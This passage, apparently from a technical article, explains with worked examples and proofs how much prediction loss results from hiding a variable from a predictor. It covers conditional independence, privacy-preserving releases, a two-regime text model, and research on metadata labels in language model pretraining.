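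The average was −0.34 bits per token, so what a premise contributes on its own overstates the cost of removing it by that amount on average. In 32% of cases, however, the value was positive, and the standalone figure was too low. Goodall and colleagues also applied a partial information decomposition and found both redundancy, averaging 0.63 bits per token, and synergy, averaging 0.32. When they replaced the premises with random ones from other essays, redundancy fell to 0.12 bits, which suggests that most of the overlap comes from the shared subject.

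For claims with four premises, the sum of the separate contributions exceeded the joint contribution by 1.41 bits per token.

These results have two limitations. First, premises for the same claim are likely to overlap because the writer chose them to support the same point, and a random pair of facts about a document might overlap less. Second, the figures come from the probabilities of a small model that is not Bayes-optimal. If the model is poor at combining two premises, for example, the figures will understate synergy. Goodall and colleagues found main effects in the same direction with two other small models, but all three models could share that weakness.

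## When hiding a variable costs nothing

If the clue in the running example always matches the coin, hiding the coin does not raise the prediction loss at all, even though the coin on its own still provides 0.531 bits of information about the next token. In general, the cost of hiding Z is zero exactly when Y and Z are conditionally independent given X. This means that, for a predictor that already has X, learning Z never changes the distribution of Y:

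p(y | x, z) = p(y | x) for every token y and every pair (x, z) that occurs

### Proof in both directions

The proof starts from the cost as a weighted average of KL divergences:

cost = Σ p(x, z) KL( p(· | x, z) ‖ p(· | x) )

If Y and Z are conditionally independent given X, each divergence is between a distribution and itself, so every term is zero. Hiding the variable therefore does not increase the prediction loss.

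Conversely, suppose the cost is zero. KL divergences are never negative, so no terms can cancel and every term must be zero. Each pair that occurs has a positive weight p(x, z), so its divergence must be zero. A KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so learning z does not change the prediction for any pair that occurs.

The predictions need not match on pairs that never occur. If X or Z is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and the predictions may differ on a set of pairs with total probability zero. The general theorem therefore requires equality only for almost every pair.

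By Bayes' rule, this condition is equivalent to p(z | x, y) = p(z | x). Hiding Z therefore adds no prediction loss exactly when the next token provides no further information about Z once X is known.

### Three ways to reach zero

Hiding Z does not increase the prediction loss if X determines Z. For example, if a letter gives its full date, an ideal predictor does equally well with the day of the week hidden, even if the next token is the name of that day. The increase in loss can never exceed H(Z | X), the uncertainty that X leaves about Z, which is zero here. This holds however hard it is to compute Z from X, because an ideal predictor has unlimited computing power. If X contains a large number, hiding its prime factors does not affect an ideal predictor, although a real model might predict much worse without them.

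X can also screen Z off from Y without determining Z. Height and vocabulary are correlated across a whole population because very short people tend to be children. Among people of the same age, there is no reason to expect the taller ones to know more words, so a predictor that is given a person's age predicts vocabulary just as well without their height, even though age does not determine height.

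The running example has the same structure if someone hides the clue and leaves the coin visible. The clue alone provides 0.320 bits about the next token, and the coin leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the clue. Hiding the clue still does not increase the prediction loss, because the clue is related to the next token only through the coin. In the spelling version, the spelling of the early word does not improve a prediction that already uses the writer's nationality.

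Finally, Z may be something unrelated to the text, such as whether the author's computer saved the file in an even or an odd second. Z is then independent of X and Y jointly, which is enough to ensure that hiding it does not increase the prediction loss. Independence from Y alone would not be enough, as the exclusive-or example showed.

Different values of X can meet the condition in different ways. Some documents may state the hidden fact, while in others that fact is irrelevant to the next token. Hiding the variable adds no prediction loss overall only if the condition holds for every value of X that occurs.

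### Why a correlated variable can be free to hide

Correlation between Z and Y means that learning Z changes the prediction of someone who has no other inputs. A zero cost means that learning Z does not change the prediction of someone who has X. Both can be true because Z may be informative about Y only through X. When the cost is zero,

p(y | z) = Σ p(x | z) p(y | x)

In this formula, Z affects the probability of y only by changing how likely each value of X is. Z therefore cannot improve the predictions of a predictor that is already given the value of X.

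In the running example, a reader who knows nothing else raises the probability of the token that matches the clue from 0.5 to 0.82 after learning the clue. A reader who already knows the coin gives the token that matches the coin a probability of 0.9, whatever the clue is.

There is a limit to how informative a free variable can be. Because I(Y; Z) can exceed the cost by at most I(X; Y), the cost has a minimum:

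cost of hiding Z ≥ I(Y; Z) − I(X; Y)

If Z predicts the next token Y better than all the visible inputs X together, hiding Z must increase the loss. A strong correlation between Z and Y does not show this without a comparison with X.

Z can influence the text even when hiding it does not increase the prediction loss. For example, an editor's instruction may determine a headline, which then shapes the article. If the article depends on the instruction only through the headline, a predictor that sees the headline can predict the article equally well without the instruction, even though a different instruction would have led to a different article.

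### Costs close to zero

Measured costs are rarely exactly zero, so it is useful to know how much a small cost allows predictions to change. A standard measure of the change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is also the largest difference in the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of tokens. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance in terms of the KL divergence. Averaged over texts, it gives

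average shift in predictions ≤ √( (ln 2 / 2) · cost in bits )

To prove Pinsker's inequality, sort the tokens into those that become more likely when the predictor learns Z and all the others. Merging the tokens within each group leaves the total variation distance unchanged and cannot increase the KL divergence, so it is enough to consider two outcomes. Let one of them have probability a with Z and b without it. Their distance is |a − b|, and the claim is that the following expression is never negative:

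KL in nats − 2(a − b)²

The expression is zero at b = a. Its derivative with respect to b is

(b − a) · [ 1 / (b(1 − b)) − 4 ]

The bracket is never negative because b(1 − b) is at most 1/4. The expression therefore falls as b rises towards a and increases beyond it, so its minimum is zero, at b = a. The factor in the bound appears because one bit is ln 2 nats. The bound extends from one text to the average because the square root is concave, so the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average.

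In the running example, hiding the coin changes the probability of the token that matches the clue from 0.9 to 0.82 when the clue is right, and from 0.1 to 0.82 when it is wrong. The average shift is

0.9 · 0.08 + 0.1 · 0.72 = 0.144

while the bound is √(0.347 · 0.211) = 0.27. Much of the slack comes from the averaging. Applying the inequality separately to right and wrong clues and then averaging gives a limit of 0.18.

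Because of the square root, an increase in prediction loss that looks negligible can allow a noticeable shift. An increase of 0.01 bits allows an average shift of up to 0.059, and an increase of 0.0001 bits allows up to 0.006. Halving the limit requires cutting the increase to a quarter.

The bound can be almost exact. Suppose two tokens are equally likely without Z, and learning Z, a fair coin flip, moves the first token's probability to either 0.56 or 0.44. The prediction shifts by 0.06 in both cases. Hiding Z raises the expected loss by only 0.0104 bits, which gives a bound that is also 0.06 to two decimal places.

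The limit applies to the average shift, so rare texts can have much larger ones.

### Hiding several variables

Hiding two variables together can increase the prediction loss even if hiding either one alone does not. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be copies of the same fair coin flip, and let Y equal both. If there are no other useful inputs, hiding one copy doesn't change the loss because the other is still visible, but hiding both increases it by 1 bit. Similarly, if a document gives a yes-or-no decision in its heading and again in its footer, deleting one statement may not affect the prediction, while deleting both leaves the predictor to guess.

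The joint cost follows from the chain rule, now with X in every term:

I(Y; Z₁, Z₂ | X) = I(Y; Z₂ | X) + I(Y; Z₁ | X, Z₂)

The last term is the increase in prediction loss from hiding Z₁ while X and Z₂ are visible. The other term on the right is the further increase from then hiding Z₂. The same rule applies to more variables if we hide them one at a time and measure each increase using only the variables that are still visible.

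The order affects the individual costs but not their total. In the running example, a predictor can lose the coin and the clue in either order:

| Order of hiding | Cost of the first step (bits) | Cost of the second step (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, then clue | 0.211 | 0.320 | 0.531 |
| Clue, then coin | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Adding the increases in prediction loss from hiding each variable alone gives 0.211 + 0 = 0.211 bits, well below the increase from hiding both. With the exclusive-or, the same sum is too high. Hiding either flip raises the loss by 1 bit, so the sum is 2 bits, but hiding both also raises it by only 1 bit.

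The joint cost is never smaller than the cost of hiding one of the variables alone, because every term in the chain rule is at least zero. If a whole group of variables is free to hide, each of its members is free too. The converse fails for copies, but it does hold if every combination of values of Z₁ and Z₂ can occur with every value of X. To see why, suppose that hiding either variable alone is free. Then

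p(y | x, z₁) = p(y | x, z₁, z₂) = p(y | x, z₂)

The left side does not depend on z₂ and the right side does not depend on z₁. If all combinations of z₁ and z₂ occur, the prediction can depend on neither, so hiding both does not increase the prediction loss. This argument does not apply to perfect copies, because their values never differ.

This condition gives little protection in practice because it requires the increases in loss to be exactly zero. Suppose Z₁ always equals Y, and Z₂ is a copy of Y that is wrong 1% of the time. All four combinations of Z₁ and Z₂ occur. Hiding Z₂ doesn't increase the loss, hiding Z₁ increases it by only 0.081 bits, and hiding both increases it by 1 bit. Someone who tests variables one at a time and then removes every variable with a small effect could greatly increase the loss. Repeating the test after each removal avoids this mistake.

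### Erasing a coin from a toy transformer

*Toy transformers may represent belief-state geometry optimally but not minimally*, an informal experiment posted on the online forum LessWrong, looked at a similar situation inside a trained model. The experiment trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. These models move randomly between unseen states and emit tokens with probabilities that depend on the state.

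The experiment extended *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), which studied the residual stream, the activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The paper found that these activations represent the probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far, including information about the future beyond the next token.

The experimenter added a random "coin" to the process that generated the sequences. The coin affected the hidden state for certain periods and then became irrelevant to prediction. Its value remained in the transformer's residual stream long after that, although the experimenter had expected the transformer to discard it.

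To test whether the model still used the coin's value, the experimenter erased it from the activations by removing the direction in which the average activations for the two values differed. The erasure did not change the model's predictive accuracy once the coin had stopped mattering, but it raised the loss sharply while the coin still mattered. The rise in loss is an important control, because an erasure that removed nothing useful would have had no effect in either period.

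The theorem explains why the loss need not change in the later period, but it gives no reason for a model to forget the coin. Training on log loss rewards better predictions, and keeping a useless value makes them worse only if it takes up capacity the model needs for something else. The experimenter tested this by narrowing the residual stream. With a single coin, the narrower model still kept the value, probably because its attention layers could recover it from earlier tokens. With many coins over six periods, narrower models lost the older coins first.

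The experiment is a limited test of the theorem, which compares the best predictor that has Z with the best predictor that lacks it. The experiment instead altered the activations of one fixed model. Erasing a variable can leave a fixed model's loss unchanged because the model never learned to use that variable, even if it would have helped. We know that the coin had become irrelevant from the design of the process, not from the erasure. The rise in loss while the coin mattered does not measure I(Y; Z | X) either. The erasure also removes only one direction, so other traces of the coin may survive.

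Small transformers can come close to optimal predictions when their inputs are intact. Abdullah X (2026) trained tiny transformers three times on each of six families of hidden Markov models and found a mean loss 0.0138 above the Bayes-optimal minimum. If that figure is in nats, the predictions could still differ from the optimal ones by up to 0.083 on average in total variation distance, by Pinsker's inequality. Such a model could therefore fail to use a variable that would slightly improve its predictions, and erasing that variable would leave its loss unchanged.

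## Withholding a variable compared with preventing its inference

Withholding Z from a predictor does not stop the predictor from inferring it. In the running example, the predictor that isn't given the coin's value still infers it from the clue, so the 0.211-bit increase in loss reflects only not being told the value. A predictor that could infer nothing about the coin would have a higher loss.

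Withholding Z does not increase an ideal predictor's loss if X determines Z, however important Z is. For example, if someone deletes the name of the country from a travel guide that still describes the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, the predictor can still infer that the country is France.

A near-zero increase in prediction loss from hiding Z can thus mean either that Z has no bearing on the next token or that Z can be inferred from X. The difference matters to someone hiding Z for privacy. In the travel guide, the small increase is a sign that the deletion has not protected anything.

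### The cost of a reduced input

Preventing the inference requires changing X as well. Let T be a reduced version of X, such as a summary, a copy with some words deleted or a copy with random errors. T is made using only X and random numbers, so it provides no further information about Y once X is known, and I(Y; T | X) = 0.

The chain rule, applied in both orders, gives

I(Y; X, T) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; T | X) = I(Y; X)

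I(Y; X, T) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; X | T)

and therefore

added cost of reducing X to T = I(Y; X | T) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; T)

This is the original identity with X as the hidden variable and T as the input that stays visible. The cost of withholding Z and the cost of reducing X add up:

H(Y | T) − H(Y | X, Z) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(Y; X | T)

An editor who blacks out a line only in the files of patients with a certain illness violates the condition on how T is made, because the editor uses Z to produce T. The black bars then reveal the illness, so T can contain information about Y that X lacks. When it does, the added prediction loss is still I(Y; X) − I(Y; T), but this is smaller than I(Y; X | T).

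Silva, Faraggi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Encoder-Decoder Structures in Machine Learning Using Information Measures*, derive the same cost for classifiers that first compress their input. They call a compression "information sufficient" if it keeps all the mutual information with the answer, and show that any shortfall equals the increase in the lowest cross-entropy the classifier can reach. A trained model has a further loss if it uses T imperfectly. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) studies models that reconstruct a text from a corrupted copy. It splits their expected log loss into the ambiguity of the input, the information lost in the model's internal representation, and the mismatch between the model's predictions and the best ones available from that representation.

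Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, applies the idea to language models that merge different states of the world into one internal code. The model still sees the text so far, but its code may not distinguish, say, Spanish from Portuguese. The lowest expected loss then exceeds the minimum for a model that knows the exact state by

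I(next token; state | text so far, code)

This excess is zero only if merged states have the same next-token distribution in almost every context that occurs in training. Dalla Riva checked the formula by exact calculation on small collections built from translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *The Communist Manifesto*, with the language as the state. He also points out that a merge that does not raise the training loss can raise the loss on other texts that contain contexts where the merged states have different next-token distributions.

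### Removing the coin from the clue

The coin and the clue together provide 0.531 bits of information about the next token. Withholding the coin removes 0.211 of those bits. Preventing the predictor from inferring the coin requires T to be independent of it. Researchers who study data release call this requirement perfect privacy.

No part of the clue can meet this requirement. Let a be the probability that the clue is 1, given some value of T. Since the clue matches the coin 90% of the time, the probability that the coin is 1 is

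0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

If T reveals nothing about the coin, this probability must stay at 0.5, which requires a = 0.5. The same holds for every value of T, so T reveals nothing about the clue either. Removing every trace of the coin therefore means discarding the clue, which loses the remaining 0.320 bits:

0.531 = 0.211 + 0.320

In *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015) consider any observed variable that has two values and is correlated with a private variable. They prove that if a release made from the observed variable is independent of the private variable, it is also independent of the observed variable.

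One could accept a weaker guarantee and flip the clue at random some of the time:

| Chance of flipping the clue | How often the result matches the coin | Information about the coin (bits) | Added cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.531 | 0 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.320 | 0.122 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.119 | 0.245 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.320 |

Flipping a quarter of the clues removes 78% of the information about the coin and 77% of the information about the next token. The two percentages are nearly equal because the clue helps predict the next token only by giving information about the coin.

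When a clue X has more than two possible values, T can sometimes reveal part of it without revealing anything about the private variable. Suppose some documents contain no word whose spelling differs between British and American English, and that such documents are equally common among writers of both nationalities. T could then record only whether such a word appears, which reveals something about X but nothing about nationality. *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) proves that a release of this kind exists exactly when one can shift probability among the values of X without changing the distribution of the private variable. Asoodeh and colleagues note that this is always possible when X has more possible values than the private variable, for example when X is a long text and the private variable is a yes-or-no fact.

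Such a release may still be useless for prediction. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, therefore call perfect privacy nontrivial only if some release is independent of the private variable but not of the variable to be predicted. The shift in probability must change the distribution of Y but not that of Z. No clue in the running example could meet this condition, however many values it had, because it could reveal something about the next token only by revealing something about the coin.

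### When preventing the inference is free

Suppose an invoice lists some prices and carries the initials of the clerk who typed it. Y is the total, which the prices determine, and Z is the clerk's identity, which has nothing to do with the prices. The initials reveal the clerk, so withholding the clerk's name alone costs nothing. Deleting the initials as well prevents the inference, and this is also free. If A is the prices and B the initials, then T = A and the added cost is

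I(Y; A, B | A) = I(Y; B | A) = 0

This is possible because the initials, which reveal Z, add nothing about Y once the rest of the invoice is known, and the rest reveals nothing about Z. If clerks specialised in different products, the prices would also be evidence of who typed the invoice, and deleting the initials would no longer be enough to prevent Z from being inferred.

Sometimes T has to combine parts of X instead of deleting one. *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy* (2019) describes a release that shows whether two entries in a dataset are equal while revealing nothing about either entry. Suppose two people vote yes or no by independent fair coin flips, and the next word of a report is "agreed" or "disagreed". If Z is the first person's vote, a T that records only whether the votes match keeps all the information needed to predict the word and hides Z perfectly. Deleting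 only the first vote would also hide Z, but it would raise the loss by 1 bit.

This T is safe only if the predictor receives nothing else, because T and the second vote together reveal the first vote. Checking each input separately is therefore not enough to show that a predictor cannot infer Z.

The two costs can occur in quite different combinations. In this table, the added cost is for the T that loses least among those independent of Z:

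| Case | Cost of withholding Z (bits) | Added cost of preventing inference (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.211 | 0.320 | 0.531 |
| Clue always matches the coin | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Exclusive-or of two flips | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clerk's initials on an invoice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the exclusive-or case, the visible flip is independent of the hidden one from the start, so there is no inference to prevent.

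The total can never be less than the unconditional mutual information I(Y; Z). If T is independent of Z, giving Z to a predictor that has T would lower its loss by at least I(Y; Z), because the unconditional figure is never too high for independent inputs. Even with that help, the predictor could not do better than one that has all of X and Z. Hence

I(Y; Z | X) + I(Y; X | T) ≥ I(Y; Z)

If a fact predicts the next token on its own, withholding it can leave prediction loss unchanged, but preventing its inference always increases the loss. The invoice example avoids this increase only because the clerk's identity is unrelated to the total.

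### Corielli's two-regime model of text

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, gives a small model of text in which an ideal predictor has to infer a hidden state from what it has read. The text consists of two tokens, 0 and 1, and is generated under two regimes. In the deterministic regime, the next token is always the opposite of the last one, while in the random regime it is a fair coin flip. The regime usually stays the same from one token to the next but can change, and the text never states which regime is in force.

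Corielli uses the model to examine when text alone is a good basis for prediction. His condition is that the next token should be independent of the circumstances outside the text once the text is known, or nearly so:

I(next token; latent state | text) ≈ 0

With the text as X and the latent state as Z, the left side is the cost of hiding Z. Corielli does not calculate its value, but the model makes this easy. Let p be the probability of the deterministic regime given the text so far. The predictor gives the alternating token a probability of p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2. Writing H₂ for the entropy of a choice between two outcomes, its expected loss is H₂((1 + p)/2). A predictor that knew the regime would have a loss of 0 in the deterministic regime and 1 bit in the random one, which averages to 1 − p. So for a given text,

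cost of hiding the regime = H₂((1 + p)/2) − (1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the cost is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where the text determines the regime, and largest at p = 0.6, where it reaches 0.322 bits. Averaging this cost over all texts gives I(Y; Z | X).

The value of p depends on how much text the predictor sees. Suppose the regime persists with probability 0.9, both regimes are equally common, and the first token is a fair coin flip. The last token alone gives no information about the regime, because 0 and 1 are equally frequent in both, so p stays at 0.5. The last token still helps predict the next one, because it determines which token would continue an alternation. The lowest loss achievable from the last token alone is 0.811 bits.

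Suppose the predictor is now given the last two tokens. If they differ, as they do in 75% of texts, p rises to 0.633. If they are the same, the regime must have been random at the last token, and p falls to 0.1. The lowest loss is now 0.764 bits on average, and withholding the regime raises the loss by 0.264 bits. Preventing the inference by cutting the text back to the last token adds another 0.048 bits. Apart from rounding, the two increases sum to the 0.311 bits at p = 0.5. Unlike the clue in the running example, this text has a useful part, the last token, that is independent of the hidden variable.

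Corielli's own central quantity, the "sufficiency gap", measures something else. It applies when the true regime is random but the text looks deterministic. The next token then has an entropy of 1 bit, while the predictor's distribution has an entropy of only H₂((1 + p)/2). The gap is the difference, 1 − H₂((1 + p)/2), and so measures how far the predictor understates the uncertainty in that one regime:

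| p | Probability of the alternating token | Cost of hiding the regime (bits) | Sufficiency gap in the random regime (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.204 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.322 | 0.278 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.186 | 0.714 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.035 | 0.955 |

As the text becomes more convincing, the gap approaches 1 bit while the added prediction loss falls to zero. The added loss falls because it is an average weighted by how often each regime occurs after such a text, and at p = 0.99 the random regime occurs only 1% of the time.

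The extra loss in the random regime also differs from the gap. At p = 0.9, the extra loss is 1.198 bits and the gap is 0.714 bits. The extra loss is larger because the predictor often gives the token that occurs a probability of only 0.05. In the deterministic regime, the extra loss is 0.074 bits. The cost of 0.186 bits is the average of the random and deterministic losses, weighted by 0.1 and 0.9 respectively.

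In the deterministic regime, the true entropy is zero, so subtracting the predictor's entropy gives −H₂((1 + p)/2), which is −0.286 bits at p = 0.9. The average over both regimes is 0.1 · 0.714 − 0.9 · 0.286 = −0.186 bits, which is exactly minus the cost. The predictor is overconfident in the random regime and underconfident in the deterministic one, and on average it is more uncertain than a predictor that knows the regime.

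A small value of I(next token; latent state | text) is therefore less reassuring than Corielli's condition might suggest. At p = 0.99, hiding the state adds only 0.035 bits to the expected loss, but one time in a hundred the predictor gives 99.5% to a token whose true probability is 50%. Corielli stresses that the predictor's own probabilities cannot reveal this, since they depend only on the text. Flattening the predictions by raising the sampling temperature doesn't help either, because he proves that it makes errors more frequent in the deterministic regime without supplying any information about which regime applies.

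A signal from outside the text, such as a retrieved document or tool output, can help. Corielli models it as a report of the regime that is correct with some fixed probability. At p = 0.5, a report that is right 90% of the time recovers 0.172 of the 0.311 bits. When a text misleadingly suggests the deterministic regime, a report of the random regime makes that regime more probable than the deterministic one only if the report's reliability exceeds p. At p = 0.95, the deterministic regime still has a probability of 0.68 after a 90% reliable report of the random regime. These figures assume that the predictor weighs the report correctly, and Corielli notes that a language model can do so only if it has learned what such reports mean.

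## Hiding a fact about a whole document

In Corielli's model, the regime can change from one token to the next, but many facts that someone might want to hide, such as a document's source, topic or language, stay the same throughout. An ideal predictor that does not receive such a fact can gradually infer it from the text, so hiding it usually increases the loss less and less as the document goes on. The expected total increase cannot exceed the uncertainty about the fact, however long the document is.

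### The total over a document

Let the document consist of the tokens Y₁ to Yₙ. When the predictor reaches token t, X is all the tokens before it, so hiding Z raises the loss on that token by I(Yₜ; Z | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁). The chain rule adds these costs up:

I(Y₁; Z) + I(Y₂; Z | Y₁) + … + I(Yₙ; Z | Y₁…Yₙ₋₁) = I(Y₁…Yₙ; Z)

Because mutual information is symmetric, the right side is also the amount that a reader of the whole document learns about Z:

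I(Y₁…Yₙ; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | Y₁…Yₙ) ≤ H(Z)

The total cost is therefore at most H(Z), and the average cost per token is at most H(Z)/n.

Treating log loss as code length explains why this limit exists. Someone storing the document could write Z at the top, using about H(Z) bits, and then use Z to encode the text in fewer bits. If Z saved more than H(Z) bits on the text, the two parts together would be shorter than the best possible code for the text alone.

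Suppose Z is a fair coin and every token agrees with it 90% of the time, independently of the other tokens once the coin is known:

| Token | Loss without Z (bits) | Loss with Z (bits) | Cost of hiding Z (bits) | Total cost so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2nd | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 | 0.742 |
| 3rd | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.120 | 0.862 |
| 4th | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.060 | 0.922 |
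| 5th | 0.504 | 0.469 | 0.035 | 0.957 |

The second row is the running example, with the first token as the clue. The total is 0.997 bits after ten tokens and never exceeds 1 bit.

The limit assumes that the predictor uses all the earlier tokens. If it uses only the previous token, it has just that one token as evidence about the coin at every step, so hiding the coin raises its loss by 0.211 bits per token, or about 211 bits over a thousand tokens. The limit is also of little use if Z keeps changing. In Corielli's model, with a regime that persists 90% of the time, each token can add as much as 0.469 bits of new uncertainty about the regime, and the total increase in loss can grow with the length of the text.

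The added prediction loss can rise from one token to the next. Suppose contracts from two countries are equally common, follow the same template, and name the country's courts only in the last line. Hiding the country adds no loss until that line, where it adds 1 bit.

There is also a limit for each single document. By Bayes' rule, the extra loss over a document in which Z has the value z adds up to

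log [p(z | y₁…yₙ) / p(z)] ≤ −log p(z)

When Z is a fair coin, hiding it adds at most 1 bit to the loss on any document, but it can add more than that to the loss on a single token. If the first token does not match the coin and the second does, hiding the coin raises the loss on the second token by 2.322 bits. It has already lowered the loss on the first token by the same amount, because a predictor that knew the coin would have put most of its probability on the wrong token.

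### Artificial grammars with five labels

Several groups have trained language models with and without labels that describe the whole document. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial texts, for which the uncertainty about the labels is known exactly. Each text starts as a single symbol, and in each of five rounds, grammar rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones. A fair coin flip chooses between two sets of rules for each round. The five flips are the document's labels and select one of 32 grammars, so H(Z) is 5 bits.

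The researchers trained 12-layer transformers under four conditions: with no labels, or with the first one, the first three or all five labels at the start of half the documents. A neutral mask token replaced every missing label, which kept the input length the same.

The loss was substantially lower with labels at test time than without them. When test-time labels were absent, all four kinds of model did about equally well. At the five positions Higuchi and colleagues list, the losses differ by at most 0.0005, presumably in nats.

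Both results fit the identity. Five rounds of replacement give between 32 and 243 symbols, or about 100 on average if the two lengths of rule are equally common. Hiding all five labels can therefore cost up to about 0.05 bits per symbol. The loss itself is only about 1.1 bits, so a difference of that size would be easy to see. As for the tests without labels, a model that saw labels in training has no more information about a new, unlabelled text than a model that never saw any. The lowest reachable loss is the same for both. (Equal losses do not prove that the models reached it, since they could all be equally far above it.)

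Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recover the labels from the models' internal activations. After five symbols, the classifiers did little better than chance on models trained with three or five labels, but notably better on the model trained without labels. After 50 or 100 symbols, the difference had largely disappeared. A prediction without labels averages p(y | x, z) over the possible labels, weighted by p(z | x). Higuchi and colleagues suggest that a model that often receives the labels learns p(y | x, z) more easily but learns to infer the labels, p(z | x), less well.

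In a separate test, the models received the beginning of a text and had to complete it. The score is the fraction of completed texts that the grammars allow:

| Labels in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| One | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| Five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

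The scores for the shortest prompts are hard to reconcile with the equal losses. If a model sampled continuations from its own probabilities and only 7.2% were grammatical, it would assign most of its probability to texts that never occur. Its expected loss on the rest of the document would exceed the minimum by at least log (1/0.072) = 3.8 bits, or about 0.04 bits per symbol. The measured losses of the four kinds of model differ by about a fiftieth of that.

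One possible explanation is that the models always chose the most probable next symbol instead of drawing at random. For one-symbol prompts, the model trained with one label scored 0.2 ± 0.4. Five training runs would give exactly these figures if each resulting model always produced the same text and one of the five texts was grammatical. Always choosing the most probable symbol can make a model produce texts that rarely occur in the data, where bad predictions barely affect the average loss. Higuchi and colleagues do not discuss this, so it is a guess.

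### Labels on web pages

Real documents are longer than these artificial texts, and their labels often carry little information by comparison. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. In 90% of the documents, a label came before the text. The label was the page's full web address, a score for its educational quality, or its topic and format, each from a list of 24. The loss covered only the text.

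Web addresses lowered the training perplexity from the start. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits, so a lower value means better predictions. Quality scores and the 576 combinations of 24 topics and 24 formats made no noticeable difference.

The limit H(Z)/n could explain the second result. A label with 576 possible values carries at most log 576 = 9.2 bits. Over 4,096 tokens, the longest sequence in the experiment, this is at most 0.002 bits per token, which would change the perplexity by less than 0.2%. The researchers split longer documents and repeated the label before each part, so the limit applies to each part separately. A quality score carries at most 1.6 bits, because the collection contains only pages with scores of 3, 4 or 5.

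This is an interpretation, and Fan and colleagues do not calculate the limit. It is also weaker for short pages. On a 500-token page, knowing the topic and format could lower the loss by up to 0.018 bits per token, and so the perplexity by up to 1.3%, which might be visible on a careful plot.

The models may still have used the labels despite the lack of a visible change. When Fan and colleagues gave the model trained on topics and formats a suitable label at test time, its average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 46.7% to 47.5%. In another test, they exaggerated the label's effect on the model's predictions, and GPT-4o's average rating of its continuations of history prompts rose from 5.35 out of 10 without a label to 7.15. A label can strongly affect the first few words of a text and still save only a few bits in total, because the text itself then reveals the topic.

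Unlike a topic, a full web address is usually unique to one page and may include words from the title. Its uncertainty is therefore much larger than 9.2 bits, so the limit allows a visible drop in loss. If an address reveals five title words that would each have added 10 bits to the loss, it lowers the total loss by 50 bits, or 0.012 bits per token over 4,096 tokens.

A follow-up from November 2025 supports this explanation. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained separate models on different parts of the address. The part after the domain name was enough to lower the loss almost as fast as the full address did. They attribute the drop to copying, since this part often summarises the page and contains some of the words that follow. For an ideal predictor, copying is a perfectly good use of Z, and the loss it prevents is part of the cost of hiding the address. (One sentence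 of the paper credits the "https://" at the start of the address instead, but this seems to be a slip. A prefix that is either "http://" or "https://" carries at most 1 bit per page.)

### Faster training without a lower loss

The main finding of the follow-up is that labels can help a model learn even if they barely affect its loss. The researchers kept the earlier setup and added more detailed labels: quality scores in steps of a tenth, and topics and formats that a language model described in its own words. They also tried five learnable tokens that were the same in front of every document. The table compares the models' average accuracy on nine benchmarks, without any label at test time, with the limit that follows from the number of values each label can take:

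| Label in training | Most that hiding it can cost per document (bits) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Five tokens, always the same | 0 | 47.1% |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 1.6 | 46.6% |
| Quality score, 26 levels | 4.7 | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 classes | 9.2 | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free wording | no fixed limit | 47.3% |
| Full web address | no fixed limit | 47.7% |

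Accuracy does not rise with the number of bits. The limit for the detailed quality score is about half the limit for the 576 classes, yet only the score improved accuracy. A model trained with the score needed only 60 billion tokens to match the accuracy of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. The five constant tokens carry no information, so an ideal predictor would lose nothing without them, but they also seem to have improved accuracy slightly. Any effect they have must be on how the network learns.

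Fan and colleagues found no clear relation between training loss and accuracy among the models that beat the baseline. Only web addresses visibly made the loss fall faster.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, report a similar mismatch. They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. One model saw the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and plain text for the rest. They compared it with a standard model and with a standard model that had 80 billion more tokens:

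| Training | Perplexity on held-out text | Average accuracy on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 13.2 | 55.7% |
| With domain names, 160 billion tokens | 13.3 | 56.7% |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 12.9 | 56.7% |

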